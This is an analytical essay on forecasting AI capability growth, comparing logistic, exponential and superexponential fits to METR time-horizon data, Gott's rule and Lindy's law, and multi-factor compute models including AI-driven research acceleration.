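The early inflection point depends heavily on measuring errors in minutes instead of logarithms. Suppose a curve overestimates GPT-4's time horizon of 5.4 minutes by 100% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20%. The errors are 5.4 minutes and 35 minutes, so after squaring, the 20% error counts 41 times as much as the 100% error. If the errors are measured in logarithms before squaring, the GPT-4 error counts 14 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error.

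A curve fitted to the time horizons in minutes therefore depends mostly on the newest models. The last five of the 15 models, released between February and November 2025, had time horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. These rise in roughly a straight line, and a logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the best fit puts the inflection point among them.

The paper doesn't give the height of the ceiling, but METR's published figures allow a rough reconstruction, as they include time horizons on the old tasks for eight of the 15 models. A logistic fitted to those eight horizons in minutes, with its inflection point at 6 June 2025, levels off at about 3.5 hours. Its typical error is 7 minutes. It gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 12 seconds, which is too low by a factor of 26, but this makes little difference to the fit because the error is only about five minutes.

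Errors in fitting a curve to METR's estimates are better measured in logarithms than in minutes, because the uncertainty in the estimates is roughly proportional to their size and logarithms give equal percentage errors equal weight. METR's 95% range for GPT-5 on the old tasks was 68 to 281 minutes, and the estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214 when the tasks changed. A curve that passes within 5 minutes of such estimates is partly fitting noise. Measuring errors in minutes can still be reasonable, for example if an employer cares about how many hours of work AI can take over.

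### Has the growth rate halved?

On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens, reaching twice its initial value at the inflection point. METR found that on the old tasks, which Ge and colleagues used, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 165 days for models since 2023, and 109 days for models since 2024. If growth had been following a single logistic curve towards an inflection point in June 2025, the doubling time should have been longer in the later periods.

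The old data contain a slowdown that may have influenced the fit. Time horizons doubled about every 110 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 165 days from then until GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But models passed through most of the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes during the faster period, so at least some of the slowdown is probably an effect of the time-horizon scale.

Later models provide a stronger test. The reconstructed logistic forecasts a time horizon of 3.1 hours for February 2026, by which point its doubling time has lengthened to about two years. Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month, and even the bottom of the range Cotra gives for it, 5.3 hours, is well above the forecast. The new tasks tend to give recent models somewhat higher estimates, but the largest increase METR reported was 55%, for GPT-5, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly four times the forecast.

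Extending METR's original trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at seven months per doubling also gives about three hours for February 2026. The logistic and exponential forecasts differ in the long run, but for that date they were almost the same, and both were far too low.

The two-part model is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't give its ceiling either. The model matches METR's exponential until July 2026, when that trend reaches about six hours. By then both abilities have passed their inflection points and are above half their final levels, so each can at most double and the time horizon can at most quadruple. It would probably grow much less, since base ability is already 19 months past its inflection point. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, as the reports suggest, it is nearly seven times the July level, which is more than the model allows.

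This counts against the forecast, but not necessarily against the explanation. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there were no further breakthroughs, so a defender could say that another arrived in 2026. That claim would be testable only if someone defined "breakthrough" in advance.

### A forecast from the exponential also fell short

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that AI models would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. At the time, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40.

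Seven weeks later she wrote that the forecast already looked much too low. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is close to the top of her January range and well below her March guess, although METR's tasks have changed since then.

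The forecast was sensitive to the doubling time. Starting from five hours in November 2025, 13 months of exponential growth gives 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 41 hours if it is 4.3 months, and 61 hours if it is 3.6 months. A forecaster who correctly assumes exponential growth still has to decide how much past data to use when estimating the rate, and in this case going back to 2019 made the estimate too low.

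### Four shapes that fit equally well

A statistical reanalysis by Moss, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits several shapes to METR's results. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates them together. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length can differ. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

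- A straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon.
- A quadratic curve that bends upwards, which means superexponential growth.
- A power law, which can bend either way.
- An S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

All four curves fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The table shows the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 125 years as a threshold for an AI system that can automate coding.

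| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold 10 months apart and the second two and a half years apart. The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold.

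The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss warns that all the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. The times for the longest tasks may be far off. In a reply to the post, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

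Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve with a ceiling on hours, which bends downwards from the start on a logarithmic chart. Moss's S-curve has a ceiling on ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of hours, so on the same chart it first bends upwards and only later flattens. The recent acceleration therefore counts against a single logistic in hours, but could be the lower half of an S-curve in ability.

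METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because ceilings estimated from early data are unreliable, but neither reason rules out a ceiling.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long, because METR had not accounted for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. People who work with METR replied that its method already allows for much of this variation, and Moss withdrew part of the argument. A similar model by the METR statistician gave recent leading AI models 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's own estimates. This disagreement is mainly about the level of the curve. In Moss's analysis, the stricter definition of 80% success delays the forecast dates by 10 to 20 months, whichever curve shape is used.

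### Is growth speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) backtests eight curves, scoring them mainly by their average error over the six months after the data used to fit them. This is a harder test than fitting curves to all the data at once, as Ge and colleagues did.

Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: its general capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress on the first three had accelerated, compared with a constant trend since 2023. The best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For time horizons, this means exponential growth that switched to a faster rate. But several curves with continuously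 accelerating growth did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which also makes a change of pace difficult to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of maths and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

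None of the eight curves slows down, so the test could not have identified a plateau. It is still relevant to the two-part model, because Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both link the recent gains to reasoning. A one-time boost from reasoning would have raised the line without changing its slope, but Epoch AI also found a steeper slope, though its data can't show how long that will last. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computation to answer each question, and more reinforcement learning, at about the same time, so "reasoning" may stand for several changes.

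Another possible cause of acceleration is that AI systems now help develop their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. With less confidence, METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

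If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, time horizons should now be doubling about every two months, but the reported doubling time is 3.6 months. However, a recent change would only slowly alter a trend fitted to several years of data, and Anthropic's progress may differ from that of other companies.

Growth in time horizons could also accelerate because very long tasks are easier to divide. Cotra points out that several people can hardly share the work of fixing one small bug, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can do. If AI agents can reliably finish 80-hour tasks, some could plan a larger project while others do the pieces, and the time horizon might then rise very quickly. She doubts this will fully work. People who work on one part of a project still benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project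 into pieces that can be done without that understanding might itself take two months.

### Which shapes remain possible?

The data are now strong evidence against a logistic curve in hours with its inflection point in mid-2025. They are also evidence against a single exponential with a seven-month doubling time since 2019. METR's 95% range for the doubling time among models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, well below the single trend's 196 days. Epoch AI's backtest also favours a change of pace over one constant trend.

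An exponential with a doubling time of about four months still fits the data, as do superexponential growth and a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling. METR's range for the doubling time is wide enough to hide a 20% fall in the growth rate. A logistic that has lost 20% of its initial growth rate is at 20% of its ceiling. With the best time horizon at 40 hours, the ceiling could be as low as 200 hours, or about five work weeks. On a Richards curve with ν = 2, which slows later, it could be as low as 90 hours. A strict bottleneck could stop growth at any point without any earlier sign in the data.

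The next table starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and shows what several of these possibilities imply a year later.

| Growth after November 2026 | Time horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 130 hours |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 200 hours, currently doubling every 3.6 months | 160 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 400 hours |
| Doubling time starts at 3.6 months and shortens by 10% with each doubling | 580 hours |

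One measurement would not settle the matter, because the top of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom. Longer tasks should narrow the ranges for new models, but a forecaster would still need results from several models to distinguish 160 hours from 400, and probably more to distinguish 400 from 580. These figures apply only to tasks like METR's.

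## What should a forecaster assume when the causes of a trend are unknown?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, recommends that forecasters who don't understand what drives a trend use Lindy's law: on average, a process will continue for about as long as it has continued already. In a May 2026 post, he accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. But he lists several plateaus that forecasters expected too early, and argues that the slowdown need not begin just when someone is analysing the data. He thinks the best way to predict the slowdown is to understand the process behind the trend.

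Many people date the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when Alexander wrote. Using Lindy's law, he would expect it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. He concludes that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what will stop the trend or explain why they reject Lindy's law.

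### Where the 22% comes from

The calculation uses a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and the present is a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if that fraction is no more than T/(T + t), so

P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

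This probability equals one half when t = T, so the median remaining life is the trend's current age. A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years. It has a 42% chance of ending within five years, so the rule gives little support for confidently extending the trend that far. The central 95% range for its remaining life runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

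Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting another 2 years 8 months to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later. Caves (2000) quotes Gott's account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

Alexander's "on average" has to refer to the median, because the mean remaining life under Gott's rule is infinite. If every trend that survived another 100 years then stopped, the mean for a seven-year-old trend would be 19 years. With a cut-off at 1,000 years it would be 35, and it keeps growing as the cut-off gets later. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that a finite mean proportional to present age requires very long lives to be rarer than under Gott's rule. For the mean remaining life of a trend of age T to equal T, the chance of lasting t more years must be (T/(T + t))². The median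 for a seven-year-old trend is then only 2.9 years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 40%.

Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers, and reads on a sign that this one last erupted 10 minutes ago, wouldn't be surprised to see an eruption within the hour, and the rule gives that an 86% chance. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

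The same formula follows from an assumption that may suit trends better. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but the forecaster does not know the risk and treats all values as equally likely. Surviving seven years is evidence that the risk is low, and averaging over the possible risks gives T/(T + t). If the forecaster knew the risk, the trend's age would not change the forecast. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds a constant risk of extinction among even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer and cattle. A species' chance of extinction did not depend on how long it had existed.

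### Is now a random moment?

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) says he would not apply his rule to a couple at their wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. People may likewise ask how long a trend will last because it has become impressive or seems to be in trouble, and either can happen late in its life.

If the number of people asking how long a trend will last grows in proportion to the trend's age, someone who asks has a 75% chance of being in the second half of the trend's life. The chance that a trend of age T lasts at least t more years is then (T/(T + t))². A seven-year-old trend again has a 40% chance of ending within two years. If interest instead peaks while a technology is new, someone who asks is more likely to be in the first half.

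The forecaster also has to choose a start date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. The table applies Gott's rule in 2026 to five possible start dates. Its landmarks for 2017, 2022 and 2024 are among those in the development of language models that Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists.

| Start | What happened | Median remaining life | Chance of an end within two years |
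|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 13% |
| 2017 | Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | Usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained with human feedback | 4 years | 33% |
| 2024 | Models that reason step by step | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander also describes the rule as a way to predict when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. Epoch AI's backtest suggests that METR's time horizons began growing faster with the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Counting from then, the trend was less than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the chance of another change within two years was about 55% under the rule. The rule does not predict the direction of the change, so growth could speed up again.

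### Years, doublings or hours?

Gott's rule gives different answers depending on whether a forecaster measures the trend's age in years or in doublings. At METR's long-run average of 196 days per doubling, time horizons doubled about 13 times in seven years. At the recent pace of roughly four months per doubling, another 13 doublings would take only 4.3 years and multiply time horizons by about 8,000. Seven more years at that pace would multiply them by two million.

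Measuring progress in hours gives an even more extreme answer. If today's 40-hour time horizon is a random point between zero and the final level, the median final level is 80 hours, one doubling away.

Gott's argument assumes that we observe a trend at a random time, which is a reason to measure a technology's age in calendar years rather than hours of research. But the total research done so far might be a better measure. If that total doubles every two years, researchers will do as much work in the next two years as in all the years before, however old the field is.

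### When lifetimes are partly known

In a 2000 paper, Caves tests Gott's rule on cases with known answers. One is an atom in an excited state that lasts 20 minutes on average. If the atom has been in that state for 15 minutes, the rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour. The true chance is 5%, no matter how long the atom has already been in that state. The rule also gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

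Gott replies that the rule is for cases where nobody has data on lifetimes. The philosophers Monton and Kierland defend him on this point in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, and agree that evidence about a particular process should override the rule. They still think greater age often indicates a longer future. A marriage that has lasted 20 years will probably outlast one that began two weeks ago, even though Gott's exact formula doesn't apply to marriages.

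Caves's deeper objection, in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), is that once something's age is known, the forecast should depend only on which lifetimes seemed likely beforehand, after ruling out those that are already too short. At a random moment, about half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24.

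For this to give Gott's rule, the prior probability of a total lifetime L must be proportional to 1/L², which means that no length of time is special. Monton and Kierland get the same rule from 1/L, because they apply it only to processes that exist now, among which long-lived ones are already over-represented. Caves disagrees with them about the derivation, but he also considers the rule the best choice when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale.

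In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that the dog would not live to twice its age. The odds were two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008. Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, so a fair test would use all 24 dogs on Caves's list.

Gott ran a larger test on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his original paper appeared. His 95% range was right for 295 of the 312 whose outcomes were settled, or 94.6%. But by Caves's argument, the range should be right about 95% of the time for any sample chosen without regard to age, whatever determines the lifetimes. The range is also extremely wide, with a top about 1,500 times its bottom.

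A study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which Gott also cites, is better evidence. They found that time already spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would last.

Some readers objected that Alexander had no evidence that Lindy's law applies to growth trends. The law may work for books that stay in print, but it fails for people, and he doesn't show which of these a trend in AI resembles. Alexander concedes that he doesn't know what it would mean for AI progress to follow a Pareto distribution, the type behind his 22% figure. Defenders reply that a rough default is still a useful starting point. That is reasonable, but a rough default is also easy to override, because even limited knowledge, such as how quickly companies can build data centres, gives a forecaster a relevant time scale.

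### One process or several?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues in *Against the Copernicans* (2007) that the rule gives absurd results for combined events. Suppose play A has been running for 20 weeks and play B for 10, so the two have been running together for 10 weeks. The rule gives "B is still running" and "both are still running" the same probability at any future date, which would make A certain to last at least as long as B.

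Commenters replied that the joint run depends on the two separate runs, so a forecaster should apply Gott's rule to each play and, if the plays are independent, multiply the results. Weatherson answered that the rule needs positive evidence that the present is a random moment, which forecasters can't assume by default.

The commenters' solution is difficult to apply to technology forecasts because a trend often needs several things to continue at once. Suppose AI progress requires growth in both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, both have grown for seven years, and their risks of stopping are independent. The rule gives a (7/9)², or 60%, chance that both continue for two more years, but a 78% chance if the forecaster applies it to AI progress as a single process. The forecaster has to know something about the causes to choose between these answers.

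### Weighting several curves

A forecaster who can't choose between an exponential and a sigmoid can give each a probability. Suppose only two of the paths considered earlier for METR's time horizons are possible: doubling every 3.6 months, or a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours. By November 2028, the exponential reaches about 4,100 hours, or two working years, and the logistic reaches just under 200.

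| Weight on the exponential | Average forecast for November 2028 | Chance of more than 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 3,200 hours | 78% |
| 50% | 2,100 hours | 50% |
| 10% | 580 hours | 10% |

The weight in the first row comes from Gott's rule with a 2019 start date. With equal weights, the average is 2,100 hours, which is far from what either curve predicts. With only 10% weight on the exponential, the average is still almost three times the ceiling that the forecaster thinks is 90% likely to hold.

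The forecaster should report each curve with its weight, because someone deciding how many programmers to train needs to know about both futures. The median is a poor substitute because it jumps from about 200 hours to 4,100 as the weight on the exponential passes 50%. A damped trend would give only a single compromise path.

The forecaster can start with weights from Gott's rule or backtest results, then adjust them for what is known about the causes. A close fit to past data is a poor guide to the weights. The forecaster then updates them as new measurements arrive. Suppose a measurement in November 2027, when the exponential is at about 400 hours and the logistic at about 160, gives 200 hours, with a standard error of a factor of 1.5. That result is about four times as likely under the logistic, so a weight of 50% on the exponential falls to 20%, and a weight of 78% falls to 47%.

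This calculation works only if the true curve is on the list. If time horizons settle into doubling once a year, they will reach 160 hours in November 2028. The forecaster would then become almost certain of the logistic and its ceiling of 200 hours, even though growth was continuing. A list for AI should also include slower exponential growth, superexponential growth and sigmoids with much higher ceilings.

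## How is a multi-factor forecast of AI capability built?

A multi-factor model forecasts several causes of growth separately and then combines them. For AI, forecasters usually start with how much developers spend on computing, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it. Building the forecast takes six steps:

1. Name the causes, without counting any gain twice.
2. Measure how fast each cause is growing.
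3. Decide how the causes combine. They may multiply, partly replace one another, or advance only as fast as the scarcest one allows.
4. Find the limit of each cause.
5. Add feedback, such as AI systems speeding up AI research.
6. Carry the uncertainty in each estimate through to the final forecast.

### A worked forecast

Suppose spending on training leading AI models grows 2.5-fold a year, computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold. The last figure means that developers can match last year's performance with a sixth of the computation. The three gains multiply, because a better algorithm gets more out of every unit of computation. Training computation grows 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows

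2.5 × 1.4 × 6 = 21-fold a year

The forecaster then needs a link between effective compute and capability. Suppose capability means the time horizon, which now doubles every four months, and its logarithm rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If developers keep their budgets level instead of raising them, effective compute grows only 1.4 × 6 = 8.4-fold a year, and the doubling time becomes

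4 × ln 21 / ln 8.4 = 4 × 3.04 / 2.13 = 5.7 months

If the exponential growth rate of algorithmic progress also halves, the yearly gain from algorithms falls from 6-fold to √6-fold, or about 2.4-fold, and the doubling time becomes about 10 months. The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Time horizon in November 2028 |
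|---|---|---|---|
| All three causes continue | 21-fold | 4 months | 2,600 hours |
| Spending stops growing | 8.4-fold | 5.7 months | 730 hours |
| Spending stops growing and algorithmic progress halves | 3.4-fold | 9.9 months | 220 hours |

Logarithms also show how much each cause contributes. Spending accounts for 0.92 of the total of 3.04, or 30%, hardware for 11% and algorithms for 59%. A planner can't use a trend line fitted to time horizons to estimate the effect of a freeze in AI budgets, because the trend line doesn't include spending as a variable.

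The rates in this example are close to published ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies annual growth factors of 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, then rounds the result down to 10. It cites estimates for algorithms as high as 6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers a further 3-fold a year from improvements made after the main training run, which would bring growth in effective compute to 30-fold a year. Applying that factor to the 6-fold estimate used here would count those improvements twice, because the estimate comes from the test scores of finished models, which already include them.

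### How fast do algorithms improve?

The 6-fold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study that introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They placed 179 AI models on one capability scale, then described each model's capability C as

C = k·ln F + b

Here F is the computation used to train the model, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share the same algorithms and data. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for other models, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or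 about 6, every year.

The estimate is very uncertain because each family contains only four models. It is 4-fold a year for the LLaMA 2 family and 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1, and the full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The method also assumes that k is the same for every algorithm and scale, but some improvements may help large training runs more than small ones.

This uncertainty affects the result of the budget freeze less than one might expect. The next table shows the same calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress, with the current doubling time held at four months.

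| Yearly algorithmic gain | Doubling time if spending stops growing | Doubling time if algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 15 months |
| 4-fold | 6.1 months | 10.3 months |
| 6-fold | 5.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 20-fold | 5.1 months | 9.3 months |
| 50-fold | 4.9 months | 9.0 months |

If algorithms explain more of the past growth, spending explains less, so a spending freeze would slow growth less. Varying the assumed improvement in algorithms from 4-fold to 50-fold changes the result by little more than a month. A freeze would be far more serious only if algorithms had hardly improved.

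Ho and colleagues also provide some support for the link between effective compute and time horizons. The logarithm of METR's time horizon rises linearly with capability on their scale (R² = 0.85). Given that line and their value of k, 21-fold growth in effective compute would double the time horizon every 4.4 months. But they fitted the line to models released by 2025, and the relationship may bend for longer tasks. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or something in between.

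Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that algorithms matter even more than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual estimate, so these models used less than five times as much computation, whereas growth of 4-fold a year would have given 64 times as much after three years. A forecaster who overestimates a model's training computation will attribute to computation some gains that came from better algorithms.

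Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each account for about a third of AI's electricity demand. A freeze in spending would leave researchers with less compute for experiments than they would otherwise have had, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. That makes 5.7 months an optimistic estimate for a long freeze. The 10-month case allows for this slowdown, though the halving is only an assumption.

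### What could stop computation from growing?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training computation could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. It considered four limits on the largest training run: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delay as chips exchange data during training). It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation, an increase that takes 6.6 years at 4-fold growth a year. Power was likely to run short first, followed by chips.

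*AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats some of the ranges from that study:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images, audio and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

The upper estimate for data is more than 3,000 times the lower one, but training runs growing 4-fold a year would cross that range in less than six years.

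Two years later, power looks less likely to stop growth before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, and that new power plants and grid connections in the US will probably support runs of about 10 GW. There may not be enough power for larger runs.

Chips are a tighter constraint on the industry as a whole. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Packaging joins the processor to its memory, so a shortage of packaging or memory can delay finished chips even when processors are plentiful. A chip factory takes three to five years to build. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold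 each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The chip supply is growing 2.5-fold a year, slower than the 3.5-fold growth in the worked example, so training runs could grow at the assumed rate only by taking a larger share of the supply each year. If leading training runs now use a tenth of new computing power, for example, they would need all of it in just under seven years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts that big companies will capture a growing share for a while. If training computation grew at the same rate as the chip supply, effective compute would grow 15-fold and the doubling time would lengthen only from 4 to 4.5 months.

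Opinions differ most about data. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that developers will run out of natural text in about 2027 to 2029, and that training computation will then grow three to four times more slowly. If that slowdown is measured in log terms, growth would fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.4- or 1.5-fold a year, almost the same as under the budget freeze. Genewein and colleagues reply that developers may be able to replace natural data with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. *AI Sovereignty*'s estimate of total data includes much that developers might filter out because of its low quality.

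Latency is probably the most distant of the four limits. A Longterm Wiki summary of another Epoch AI paper puts the latency limit near 2 × 10³¹ operations, although moving data between chips would make training inefficient above about 2 × 10²⁸.

If most leading models still take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Kaplan's figures suggest for Anthropic, the 2024 study's central limit is 2,000 times larger, and growth of 4-fold a year would take five and a half years to reach it. The supply of chips for all purposes, including experiments and paying customers, may therefore become a constraint before any limit on a single training run does.

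Money could run short. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost 100-fold in five years, so a $2 billion budget would become nearly $200 billion. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI considered continued growth feasible. It listed the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend as a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, the last of which could speed growth up.

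### When AI does the research

So far the forecast has treated algorithmic progress as a fixed yearly gain. A more detailed model calculates that gain from the work that goes into it, including work done by AI systems.

The main question is whether research gets harder faster than AI adds researchers. In the equation from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, technology A grows at the rate α·S·A^(−β), where S is research effort and β measures how quickly returns diminish. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of their software lets twice as many of them run, so S is proportional to A. With constants absorbed into α, this gives

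growth rate of A = α·A^(1 − β)

Each improvement speeds up the next one if β is below 1, while progress continues but slows down if β is above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) state this condition using the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. In this equation r = 1/β, so progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

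The next table assumes that AI has just taken over all the research and that software efficiency is improving 6-fold a year at that moment.

| Returns to research, r | Total gain after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (β = 0.8) | 9-fold | 550-fold |
| 1 (β = 1) | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| 0.83 (β = 1.2) | 4.6-fold | 15-fold |

After one year the three cases differ by a factor of two, which is much less than the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate. After two years they differ by a factor of 37. In the first case the equation gives infinite efficiency after 2.8 years, so some limit missing from the equation must take effect before then. Genewein and colleagues expect such limits to turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, but they consider it unknown at what point this would happen.

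Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured by the number of human researchers. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. The estimate depends heavily on how effort is measured. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year and the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 6/ln 2, or about 2.6. But researchers also use more computation every year. If efficiency grows only 3-fold and a measure of effort that includes experiments grows 3.5-fold, r is 0.88 and the feedback loop dies down.

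Experiments also make the condition itself stricter. Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a Cobb–Douglas formula:

research effort = labour^a × experiments^(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, doubling labour raises effort by a factor of 1.4. If the computation available for experiments is fixed, effort grows only with the square root of software efficiency, and progress accelerates only if r is greater than 2. In a strict bottleneck, where each idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra AI researchers would eventually add nothing.

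Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of computation and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress. They argue that neither would necessarily prevent an acceleration, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. This argument is reasonable for experiments that give useful results on a small scale, but weaker if researchers can only tell whether an idea works by trying it in a full-sized model.

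### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic has started to publish measurements of this feedback in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. These percentages don't measure how much faster the work gets done.

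METR tried to measure the speed of progress itself and estimated, as described earlier, that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing staff and studying internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

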